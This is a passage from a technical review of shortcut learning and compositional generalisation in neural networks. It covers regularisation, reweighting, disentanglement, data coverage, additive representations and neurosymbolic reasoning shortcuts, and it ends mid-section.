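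### Penalties on the weights

*Regularization* usually means adding a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. An L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and an L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Neither penalty distinguishes a shortcut from the intended feature.

Suppose colour and shape always agree in training, and their weights have to add up to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 however the model divides the weight, even if it puts everything on colour. The L2 penalty is lowest when each weight is ½. With an L2 penalty, colour then indicates "square" on a red circle as strongly as shape indicates "circle", so the model scores the two labels equally.

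*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tested regularisation penalties on models that had some features known to be relevant and others whose role was unknown, penalising only the unknown ones. In linear models, this worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known features, because the model could use those instead. When the shortcut was correlated with useful unknown features, L1 and L2 penalties failed and sometimes made the model rely on the shortcut more. In neural networks with several layers, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with the known features.

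One method succeeded in all the linear tests by penalising features more heavily if they had a smaller causal effect on the answer. But the researchers had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, so they had effectively specified which feature to ignore.

A penalty can still make another remedy work better. On Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent but raised that of worst-group training from 76.9 to 84.6 per cent. The penalty stopped the network from memorising the exceptions in both cases, but only worst-group training then pushed it to classify them correctly by other means.

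### Are the comparisons fair?

All these methods have settings to choose, such as λ or when to stop training. If researchers choose them using the test data, or tune a new method more carefully than the old one, the new method will look better than it is. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to develop IRM, compared nine methods on seven datasets, each covering several domains. They used three explicit rules for choosing between trained models. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results on all seven datasets.

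This finding is compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested models on new domains, while those gains come from tests where the researchers knew the groups and had examples of each. But the finding does mean that a method's success with known groups is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar change.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods described as working without group labels still use examples with group labels to choose their settings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that researchers rarely compare their methods with relevant alternatives, partly because the methods make different assumptions about what people know in advance.

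### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty cell

Suppose that a dataset has two colours and two shapes, that 95 per cent of the images are red squares or blue circles, and that every colour and shape is equally common. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing the colour reduces uncertainty about the shape:

I(colour; shape) = H(shape) − H(shape | colour)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits. Giving each rare image 19 times as much weight makes all four combinations count equally, which reduces the mutual information to zero.

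Now take ten colours and ten shapes, with each value appearing in two combinations. Training fills 20 of the 100 cells, and researchers can weight those cells however they like as long as every colour and every shape stays equally common. Before seeing the colour, the uncertainty about the shape is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Once the colour is known, only two shapes are possible, so at most 1 bit remains. Therefore

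I(colour; shape) ≥ log₂ 10 − 1 ≈ 2.32 bits

With n values per concept and k combinations per value, the minimum is log₂(n/k). The table gives the result for ten values.

| combinations per value | filled cells | least possible mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| 2 | 20 | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 50 | 1.00 bit |
| 9 | 90 | 0.15 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 0 bits |

Researchers could sometimes remove the correlation if they stopped keeping all values equally common. For example, if red and blue each appear with both squares and circles, researchers could put all the weight on those four combinations. But the network would then learn nothing about the other eight colours and eight shapes.

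The remaining information allows a shortcut. If red appears only with squares and circles, a network can label a red object by checking whether it has corners. It will then call a red triangle a "square". With a similar check for each of the other colours, the network can answer correctly in all 20 filled cells without learning to recognise shapes in general.

Reweighting the training examples can't penalise a shortcut that has zero loss on every combination of parts in the training data. Worst-group training can't reject it either, because a group with no examples has no loss to minimise. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for rules that hold in every environment, and this shortcut does if the same combinations are missing from all of them. Consistent with this, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance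 can drop dramatically when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label. Training a second model on a biased model's mistakes also doesn't help, because a biased model that follows the shortcut makes no mistakes on the training data.

A network won't necessarily learn the shortcut, but these remedies can't rule it out. Retraining the last layer can, if the balanced dataset includes the missing combinations. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, again with only two of the four pairings in training. The networks answered from the digit on top and got every image wrong in at least one of the mismatched groups. Retraining the last layer on all four combinations gave high accuracy when the lower half showed other digits or clothing. It worked less well for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than the digit above them.

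So the network may need the missing combinations only to train its last layer, which would take far fewer examples. Somebody still has to collect them or create them artificially, as RCORE does with verbs and objects.

### Separating the parts inside the network

*Feature disentanglement* tries to store different properties in different parts of a network's internal vector. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Most divide the vector into z₁ and z₂, predict one label from each, and minimise

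½ × [loss₁(z₁) + loss₂(z₂)] + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. They also tested an *adversarial* method, which trains the network so that a second classifier can't read the shortcut from its internal vector.

The tasks were to recognise digits drawn with thin or thick lines, signs of fluid around the lungs in X-rays of men and women, and deposits called drusen in eye scans with or without an artificial filter. Each task had four combinations of the label and the other feature (line thickness, sex or filter). In training, 95 per cent of the images came from two of these combinations, and in the test 95 per cent came from the other two. The table shows AUC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50. Rebalancing means repeating the rare examples.

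| method | digits | chest X-rays | eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

D can be distance correlation or mutual information, among other measures. Rebalancing alone came within a point of the best method on two of the three tasks, but it was less successful at separating the properties. On balanced X-ray data, a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the part of the vector meant for the disease 67 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when the researchers added the distance-correlation penalty.

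For composed inputs, a penalty on dependence can work against the correct answer. If z₁ identifies the colour perfectly and z₂ identifies the shape perfectly, then z₁ and z₂ share at least as much information as colour and shape do. When colour and shape are correlated in the training data, the penalty therefore applies to the correct representation too. Rebalancing removes this conflict if every cell has examples, which may be why it raised the distance-correlation method's score on X-rays from 49 to 85. The conflict isn't always serious, since the mutual-information method did equally well without rebalancing. But in the grid with 20 filled cells, the two parts of a correct representation share at least 2.32 bits however the examples are reweighted, as long as all the values stay equally common. Müller and Berens had examples in all four cells, so their results don't show how well the methods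 would cope with empty cells.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Composed inputs may contain many shortcuts at once. With five concepts, each could be predictable from any of the other four, which makes 20 possible part-to-part shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) showed that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. It used UrbanCars, a set of artificial images where a network can predict the type of car from either the background or a second object.

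Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the model answers correctly if

strength of intended cue + strengths of helpful shortcuts − strengths of misleading shortcuts > 0

Suppose the car's appearance has strength 2, the background 3 and the other object 1.5. The table shows the total strength for each kind of image.

| misleading cues | no remedy | object shortcut removed | background shortcut removed |
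|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| object | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| background | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| both | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the model fail when only the background is misleading, because the object had helped it get those images right. The worst result still improves, from −2.5 to −1. Removing the background shortcut instead makes every answer correct, even though the model still uses the object. In this theory, researchers therefore need to remove only enough of the strongest shortcuts for the intended cue to outweigh the rest.

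The theory assumes that the shortcuts vary independently among examples with the same label, and that the remedy removes a shortcut completely. When Alavi applied the remedy to only half of the training examples, just 35 per cent of the predicted failures occurred. But experiments with deep networks showed the predicted pattern.

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for photographs with informative backgrounds and watermarks. When the cues changed, networks trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those trained with both shortcuts did better, and those trained with only the watermark did best. Removing the watermark could therefore make a network depend more on the background, the more harmful shortcut.

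Editing the training examples can remove a shortcut, for instance by giving each car a random background. If the edit also changes the car, the label becomes wrong. Alavi showed that such errors are especially damaging when the training data still contains another shortcut with no exceptions. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the linear model had fitted it. An L2 penalty made the model more tolerant of these errors. Automatically generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of six image benchmarks, but they worked less well than exact edits.

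## Do more data and larger models remove the problem?

Reweighting can't fill an empty cell in a table of combinations, but collecting more data might, depending on which combinations the new data covers. In the opening table of four colours and four shapes, training covers 8 of the 16 cells. More pictures of those eight combinations would leave the other eight cells empty. Pictures of red triangles would fill one of them. Adding purple objects and stars would enlarge the table and create new cells, most of them empty.

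### More images, more combinations or more values

Uselis and colleagues varied all three. They trained ResNet-50, with no pretraining, to name two properties of an object at once. Their datasets included coloured digits, hearts of different sizes and orientations, artificial scenes of animals against backgrounds, and irregular shapes they drew themselves. Other properties, such as position, varied freely. They reported each network's results from the point in training where it did best on the test, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

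With two concepts of three values each, and each value seen in two combinations, training covered six of the nine possible combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six. On the three unseen combinations, accuracy fell by 3 to 17 per cent for one concept and by 27 to 95 per cent for the other, depending on the dataset.

For coloured digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to about 22 per cent, which is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three digits. This suggests that the network was partly inferring one concept from the other, as with CLIP on the biased set of videos.

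Adding more images of the same combinations did little to help. With three values and one combination per value, the researchers increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to as many as 120,000 for two of the datasets. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. But this result was almost inevitable, because colour fully determines shape when each colour appears with only one shape. Their experiment on photographs of real objects is better evidence, since each value appeared in two combinations and extra images still didn't help.

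Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on new ones. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, for combinations of ten digits and ten colours. The training set always had 60,000 images, so doubling the number of combinations halved the number of images of each.

| combinations in training | ResNet-50 | vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| 80 of 100 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

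Adding values to each concept also helped. In one comparison, every value appeared in training with all but one of its possible partners, and accuracy rose with the number of values. That result is hard to interpret, because the share of possible combinations that appear in training also rises, from 67 per cent with three values to 90 per cent with ten. But accuracy also rose when the researchers kept the number of partners per value fixed, even though adding values then lowers that share.

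*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) varied the vocabulary of robots learning to follow three-word instructions, but always trained them on a third of the possible instructions. The full vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, which make 180 instructions. The smallest had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, which make 48. The robots did equally well on the trained instructions with either vocabulary, but their success rate on the rest was 85.1 per cent with the full vocabulary and 29 per cent with the smallest. The number of training instructions also fell, from 60 to 16, so the experiment doesn't show whether the size of the vocabulary or the number of training instructions matters more.

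### Why the web does not fill the table

Collecting more images from the web mostly adds examples of combinations that are already common, so it is unlikely to fill the gaps in the noun–adjective table from LAION-400M. If a pair such as "melted apple" never occurs in 400 million captions, its true frequency is probably below 3 in 400 million, so another 400 million captions from the same source would add about three examples at most, on average. Some cells will stay empty however much data people collect, because some combinations, such as "electric cheese", don't exist.

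More data from the same source can still help when each example adds new combinations. *-CFQ* reports that larger training sets kept reducing errors on questions that combined familiar elements in new ways, but these questions remained difficult at every size tested.

### Three phases of learning

To find out what changes inside the network as combinations are added, Uselis and colleagues measured how well sums of concept vectors reproduce its internal vectors:

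R² = 1 − (Σ |v − (a + b)|²) / (Σ |v − v̄|²)

v is the network's vector for an image, a and b are the vectors for its two concept values, and v̄ is the average of v over all images. A score of 1 means the representation is linearly factored. They also trained a linear probe on images of every combination.

| share of combinations in training | accuracy of the probe | structure | accuracy on new combinations |
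|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | below 80% | tangled | about chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | partly additive | 60–80% |
| above 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The additive structure is strong only once the training data cover most combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, 75 per cent coverage leaves only 25 combinations to generalise to.

The researchers think the additive structure explains the higher accuracy. But their evidence is partly circular. They calculated R² from images of all the combinations, including those absent from training, so a high R² already means that the network treats new combinations much like familiar ones.

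### Why a few cells can be enough

If a network already had a linearly factored representation, it would need far fewer combinations. Let a be the vector for a colour and b the vector for a shape, so that

v(colour, shape) = a(colour) + b(shape)

Red triangles are absent from the table at the start, but three of its trained cells determine their vector:

v(red, triangle) = v(red, circle) − v(blue, circle) + v(blue, triangle)

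The vectors for "circle" and "blue" cancel, which leaves red plus triangle.

Ten colours and ten shapes have 20 vectors between them. Adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape doesn't change any of the sums, so only 19 of the vectors are free. Each trained combination provides one equation, so 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100 sums. Training on two combinations per value gives 20 equations, one more than necessary.

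The cells have to be connected, though. Suppose that five of the colours appear only with five of the shapes, and the other five colours only with the other five shapes. Training then covers two separate blocks of 25 cells. Now add some vector t to every colour in the second block and subtract it from every shape in that block:

(a + t) + (b − t) = a + b

The vectors for all 50 trained cells stay the same. But the vector for a colour from the first block with a shape from the second changes by −t, and the vector for a colour from the second block with a shape from the first changes by +t. The training data don't determine t, so the 50 empty cells are undetermined. One extra cell joining the two blocks would determine t and therefore the rest of the table. So 20 well-placed cells can determine more of the table than these 50 do. The four digit pairs at the start had this weakness in an extreme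 form, since no two shared a digit in the same position.

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every new combination right. In their proof, the trained cells form a ring, like the table at the start, where red shares circles with blue, blue shares triangles with green, and so on back to red. The ring matters because it connects all the values, which two combinations per value don't guarantee. If red and blue appeared only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and crosses, every value would have two partners, but the table would still split into two unconnected blocks.

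The proof has a small slip that doesn't affect the result. The researchers count 2n independent equations for n values per concept, but there are only 2n − 1, because alternately adding and subtracting the cells around the ring gives zero. Their requirement that the vectors for each concept add up to zero supplies the missing condition. They also assume that every trained cell has the same number of images, and that the 2n concept vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no colour can be mistaken for a mixture of other colours and shapes.

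The most important assumption is that the representation is exactly additive for every combination, including the unseen ones. If it is only roughly additive, the errors build up. In a ring of 20 trained cells, working out the most distant combination takes a chain of nine. Suppose each trained cell has an independent error of the same size. Even the best weighted average of the estimates from both directions around the ring then has an error variance 9 × 11/20 times that of a single cell, or about five times.

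The theorem also applies to fitting a classifier to a representation that already exists. In the paper's experiments, a network trained from scratch developed such a representation only when the training data covered more than three quarters of the table.

### Can pretraining supply the structure?

Pretraining on a large collection might provide the additive representation, so that a few combinations would be enough. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP and with DINO, a family of vision models trained on images without captions or labels. They kept the models unchanged and calculated a vector for each concept value from two combinations per value.

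In every dataset, the best model identified at least one concept in new combinations more than 90 per cent of the time. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model was close to perfect on every concept, so the additive structure was only partial.

The researchers also trained small classifiers on the models' vectors. The table shows the two-hidden-layer classifiers' accuracy on the irregular shapes, in per cent.

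| pretrained model | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| vision transformer, CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| vision transformer, DINO | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |

Across the datasets, pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch, but all of them still improved as the classifier saw more combinations. Linear classifiers usually scored lower. In the last column, the DINO transformer reached 86 per cent with a linear classifier instead of 95. Some of the information was therefore present but not in additive form.

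### Is the additive structure necessary?

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) examine what a representation must look like if a model does generalise. They set three requirements for linear classifiers trained on a fixed representation. The representation must have room for every combination, the classifiers must classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted set of combinations, and they must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. A permitted set might be one starting combination plus, for each concept, another that differs from it only in that concept.

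For concepts with two values each, they proved that such a representation must be additive. It must also be *orthogonal*, meaning the change from red to blue is at right angles to the change from square to circle. The proof relies on gradient descent approaching the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

A small example shows why additivity isn't enough for this kind of training. Suppose a network represents four combinations by these points in a plane:

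| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| **blue** | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The table is additive, since changing red to blue always adds (1, 1) and changing square to circle always adds (2, 0). Suppose we train a colour classifier on everything except blue squares. The widest-gap boundary between the red points and (3, 1) is the line x + y = 3. The blue square has x + y = 2, so the classifier misclassifies it as red. If changing red to blue added (0, 1) instead, at right angles to the change of shape, the boundary would be y = ½ and the classifier would classify the blue square correctly.

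The three trained points determine where the blue square is, because (0, 0) + (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1). Solving the equations would give its position, but the widest-gap classifier doesn't solve them. The theorem about two combinations per value therefore requires a classifier built from the recovered concept vectors, which ordinary training may not produce.

The word "requires" in the paper's title is a little strong. If changing red to blue added (0.1, 1), the classifier would still classify the blue square correctly, but with less confidence. That breaks the requirement of equal probabilities, which the researchers call an idealisation, but few people would call it a failure to generalise. The theory also assumes the representation is fixed, but training a whole network changes it.

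For larger tables, the researchers give the number of combinations that can be enough as

1 + c(n − 1)

where c is the number of concepts and n the number of values. Two concepts with ten values need 19 combinations, as in the count above. Five concepts with ten values need only 46 out of 100,000. The representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each has. On this account a lack of space is unlikely to be what holds large models back.

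They then measured a broad range of CLIP and DINO models, and a similar family called SigLIP. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts, which is 0 when they are at right angles, was about 0.1 in the pretrained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. The pretrained models therefore have some of this structure, but not all of it.

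Uselis and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 per cent. Models with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations. This doesn't prove that the structure causes the accuracy, since better training could improve both.

### When scaling works

The most optimistic results come from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on artificial tasks built from reusable parts called modules. Each module is a matrix of weights Θ, and a task adds several of them together:

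y = Ω × ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃) x)

Here x is a list of random numbers, Ω is a matrix that all tasks share, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the chosen modules. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to output y. The formula leaves out biases, which work the same way.

With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks reached an R² of 1.00 (a perfect match with the correct outputs) on tasks they had not been trained on when the description listed the modules or named them in words. When the description scrambled this information or consisted only of worked examples, R² was still 0.95 to 0.98, though these networks had to be larger. Given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better. The number of training tasks needed for success also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

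The researchers proved that a network can approximate all such tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every task would take a number that grows exponentially. This may be why larger problems favour the general solution, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it. The paper's first version was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later change to "can lead" fits the evidence better.

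*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports an even larger jump. In each task, a transformer had to work out from examples whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions of a 15-digit binary string was odd or even. With seven hidden positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks. After training on about 122, the transformer was more than 95 per cent accurate on the others. However, it wrote down intermediate steps, so it could identify one position at a time. As with the letter-replacement functions, showing each part separately makes the problem much easier.

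### Which combinations have to be there

These successes all depend on what the training set contains. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) proved that a network designed to combine modules can identify the underlying modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing an exponential number of combinations.

Their guarantee has two coverage conditions, which Redhardt and colleagues extended to other kinds of network. *Compositional support* means that every module appears somewhere in training. *Connected support* means that the modules can't be divided into groups that never appear together in training. Without connected support, different sets of modules can produce the same training data, just as the vector t had no effect on the two blocks of colours and shapes.

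In Redhardt's experiments, breaking either condition hurt accuracy on new tasks. Making a few modules much more common did no harm, but making a few rare caused a noticeable drop. Uneven data may therefore be less of a problem than too few examples of some part. For programs, the training data also has to cover the positions and neighbours of each operation.

A different condition applies when one part can hide another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of their positions, sizes, colours and forms. If the shapes always overlap, the training pictures never show all of the one behind. The researchers proved that a network will draw every new combination correctly if four main conditions hold:

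- every value of each shape's properties appears in training
- every part of each shape is visible in at least some of the pictures
- the network draws the shapes separately and combines them by the correct rule
- it reproduces the training pictures exactly

They compared a network of this kind with a whole-input network of about the same size. One training set had random pairs of shapes. In the second, one shape varied while the other stayed almost fixed, much like one full row and one full column of a table. The figures are R² scores, where 0 means the network does no better than always drawing the average picture.

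| network | training pairs | familiar pairs | all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole-input | random | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| whole-input | row and column | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| separate shapes | random | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| separate shapes | row and column | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The same training set was enough for one design and useless for the other.

Breaking the coverage conditions hurt the separate-shapes network's performance too. When some positions were missing from training, its errors appeared at exactly those positions. When the two shapes stayed too close together, its score on all pairs fell to 0.589. But a version that broke the visibility condition still scored 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient for success but not all necessary. The researchers point out that the rule for combining parts is roughly known for objects in a scene but not for language, where a network would have to learn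 it.

### Separate inputs do not guarantee separate use

Milton Montero and colleagues found that new combinations of colour and shape often cause trouble even when feature disentanglement has already separated the two. Wiedemer and colleagues cite that work as evidence that more compositional representations have not brought the expected improvement on new data.

Their own experiment shows how this can happen. The whole-input network received every property of both shapes as a separate number, so its input was fully disentangled, but it still failed on new pairs. Its later layers could mix the properties in any way that fitted the training pictures. Redhardt and colleagues saw something similar when they gave networks an explicit list of modules. A linear classifier could still decode the modules from the deeper layers of networks that generalised, but that information had been lost in the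 networks that failed.

They found a related pattern in four image generators, using prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a linear classifier could identify from the generators' activations. This relationship explained 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success.

### Why the studies reach different answers

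The results differ most on how much of the table a network has to see in training. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch needed more than three quarters of it to do very well, while the transformer in the odd-or-even tasks needed about 2 per cent.

Part of the explanation may be that the number of combinations each part appears in matters more than the percentage of all combinations covered. In a ten-by-ten table with 20 per cent coverage, each colour appears with only two shapes. Sixteen modules can form 560 sets of three, and each module belongs to 105 of them. If researchers held out 90 per cent of the sets at random, each module would still appear in about ten. This explanation also fits the finding that more values help even when the share of filled cells falls.

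The studies also differ in how much the network has to learn for itself. An image network has to find colour and shape in the same pixels and learn how they combine. Wiedemer and colleagues supplied both the parts and the rule for combining them, and the odd-or-even tasks included intermediate steps. Redhardt's networks usually received an explicit description of the parts, but also succeeded with only examples.

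Outside artificial tasks, nobody has a complete list of the parts, so it is hard to check whether a training set connects them. Redhardt and colleagues say that finding suitable training distributions for real data remains an open problem.

A larger model can't make up for a missing connection, and it doesn't always help even when every cell has examples. Larger networks did better on Redhardt's tasks, but wider networks did worse on the hardest group in CelebA.

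## Does reading each part separately solve the problem?

A part-wise network for the digit sums applies one reader to each image separately and then adds the results. The reader is a neural network that gives a probability for each digit. The addition is ordinary code, which training doesn't change. Researchers call systems that combine a neural network with a fixed rule *neurosymbolic*.

The training labels are still only sums, so nobody tells the reader which digit an image shows. Training instead raises the total probability of all the readings that give the correct answer:

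P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every c with β(c) = y

Here x is the pair of images, y is the label, c is one possible reading of both images, and β is the known rule. If the digits range from 0 to 3 and the label is 5, the sum covers two readings, (2,3) and (3,2). The loss is the same whichever reading receives the probability.

### What a shared reader rules out

A part-wise network can't follow the first-image rule, because the code always adds two digits. It also doesn't need training on every combination, because if the reader recognises 0 and 2, the network will get their sum right even if they never appeared together in training.

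Splitting the task into reading and adding isn't enough to achieve this. Suppose a *joint reader* looks at both images at once and outputs two digits for the code to add. It can read (0,1) as (1,0), or (1,1) as (0,2), without changing the sum. Even if training includes all 16 pairs, it could read each one as any pair with the same sum, so there are 12⁶, or about 3 million, ways to read them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that a system trained to add two digits might use the variables meant for the left digit to represent the right one.

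A shared reader can't do any of this. It processes one image at a time, so it has to read a 0 the same way whatever appears beside it. If two 1s add up to 2, it must read each as 1. With all 16 pairs in training, only the correct reading fits.

This design can handle an enormous number of combinations. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) compared several neurosymbolic systems on sums of two handwritten 15-digit numbers. There are 10³⁰ possible pairs, so training can cover almost none of them. Yet the five systems that finished got the whole sum right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. A network that reads single digits with 99 per cent accuracy would read all 30 correctly 74 per cent of the time, so occasional misread digits could account for most of the errors.

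### What it leaves open

When training includes fewer pairs, several readings can fit them. Four readings fit the original pairs, in which 0 appeared only with 1, and 2 appeared only with 3.

| how the network reads 0, 1, 2, 3 | sum for 0 and 1 | sum for 2 and 3 | sum for 0 and 2 | new pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 of 12 |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 of 12 |
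| 0, 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 of 12 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 of 12 |

Training can't distinguish between these readings, but adding the pair (0,2), with a sum of 2, leaves only the correct one. For a whole-input network, nearly two billion functions would still fit the data after adding that pair.

The number of readings that fit also depends on the shared weights and the set of possible outputs. If each position had its own reader, 16 combinations of readings would fit the original pairs instead of four. If the shared reader could output any digit from 0 to 9, a second reading, in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 are read as 1, 0, 1 and 4, would still fit after the extra pair was added.

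For some rules, even full coverage isn't enough. The exclusive-or of two binary digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns (0,1) into (1,0) and (0,0) into (1,1), so the answer never changes. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on this task 20 times using handwritten digits. In every run it learned to give the right answers, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

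This mistake doesn't affect the answers while the rule stays the same, but it matters when another rule uses the digits. For instance, a network that checks whether both digits are 1 would output yes for two 0s. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network can learn when to stop while mistaking pedestrians for red lights. If a new rule allows the car to pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the same mistake could make it drive towards a pedestrian.

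### Counting the readings

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong reading of the concepts that still gives the right answers under the known rule. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues gave the idea a formal treatment in 2023. In a simplified version from van Krieken and colleagues' paper on the independence assumption, α is a function that replaces the true concepts c with the ones the network reads. The reading fits the training data if

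β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c that occurs in training

and it is a reasoning shortcut if α changes any of the concepts. The definition assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. In exclusive-or, α turns (0,1) into (1,0), and β gives 1 for both.

With a shared reader, α has to apply the same substitution φ to each part:

α(c₁, c₂) = (φ(c₁), φ(c₂))

The number of shortcuts is then the number of substitutions that satisfy every training equation, minus one for the correct reading. For example, MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and trains on four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads 2 as a, it must read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. All three readings must lie between 0 and 4, so a can be 2, 3 or 4. The first value gives the correct reading, and the other two give shortcuts in which the network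 reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

Both shortcuts give two different digits the same reading. Requiring a different reading for every digit, or a *one-to-one* reading, would rule them out.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, used a logic solver to count shortcuts in eight tasks, stopping at 10,000. The table shows five of these tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network trains on sums of two even or two odd digits. Kandinsky (reduced here) uses patterns of coloured shapes, and BDD-OIA uses driving scenes. The last column shows how many concepts their procedure had to label to remove every shortcut when readings didn't have to be one-to-one.

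| task | concepts to read | shortcuts | one-to-one shortcuts | labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The figures for Kandinsky and BDD-OIA come from a few artificial examples of each task, so they don't describe the full training sets, which might leave fewer shortcuts.

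Takemura and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. The result assumes that there are as many outputs to interpret as concepts, that readings are one-to-one, and that the intended reading is known. The researchers only sketch the proof, which relies on artificial tasks with constraints that switch on when the reading differs from the intended one. Few real tasks would contain such constraints. Their solver took about half a second or less on each of the eight tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000.

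Connecting the training examples removes the ambiguity for sums of colour and shape vectors, but not for every task. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the only rules are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, counting 0 as one more than 2. The symbols could be 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; or 2, 0, 1. The rules connect all three symbols but don't determine which number the first one stands for. Labelling any one symbol would determine the other two.

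### Which shortcuts does training produce?

A *symmetry* relates the three readings of the cycle. It is a relabelling that turns every reading that fits into another that fits. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) distinguishes the alternative readings that symmetry permits from those a given architecture can produce and those training selects.

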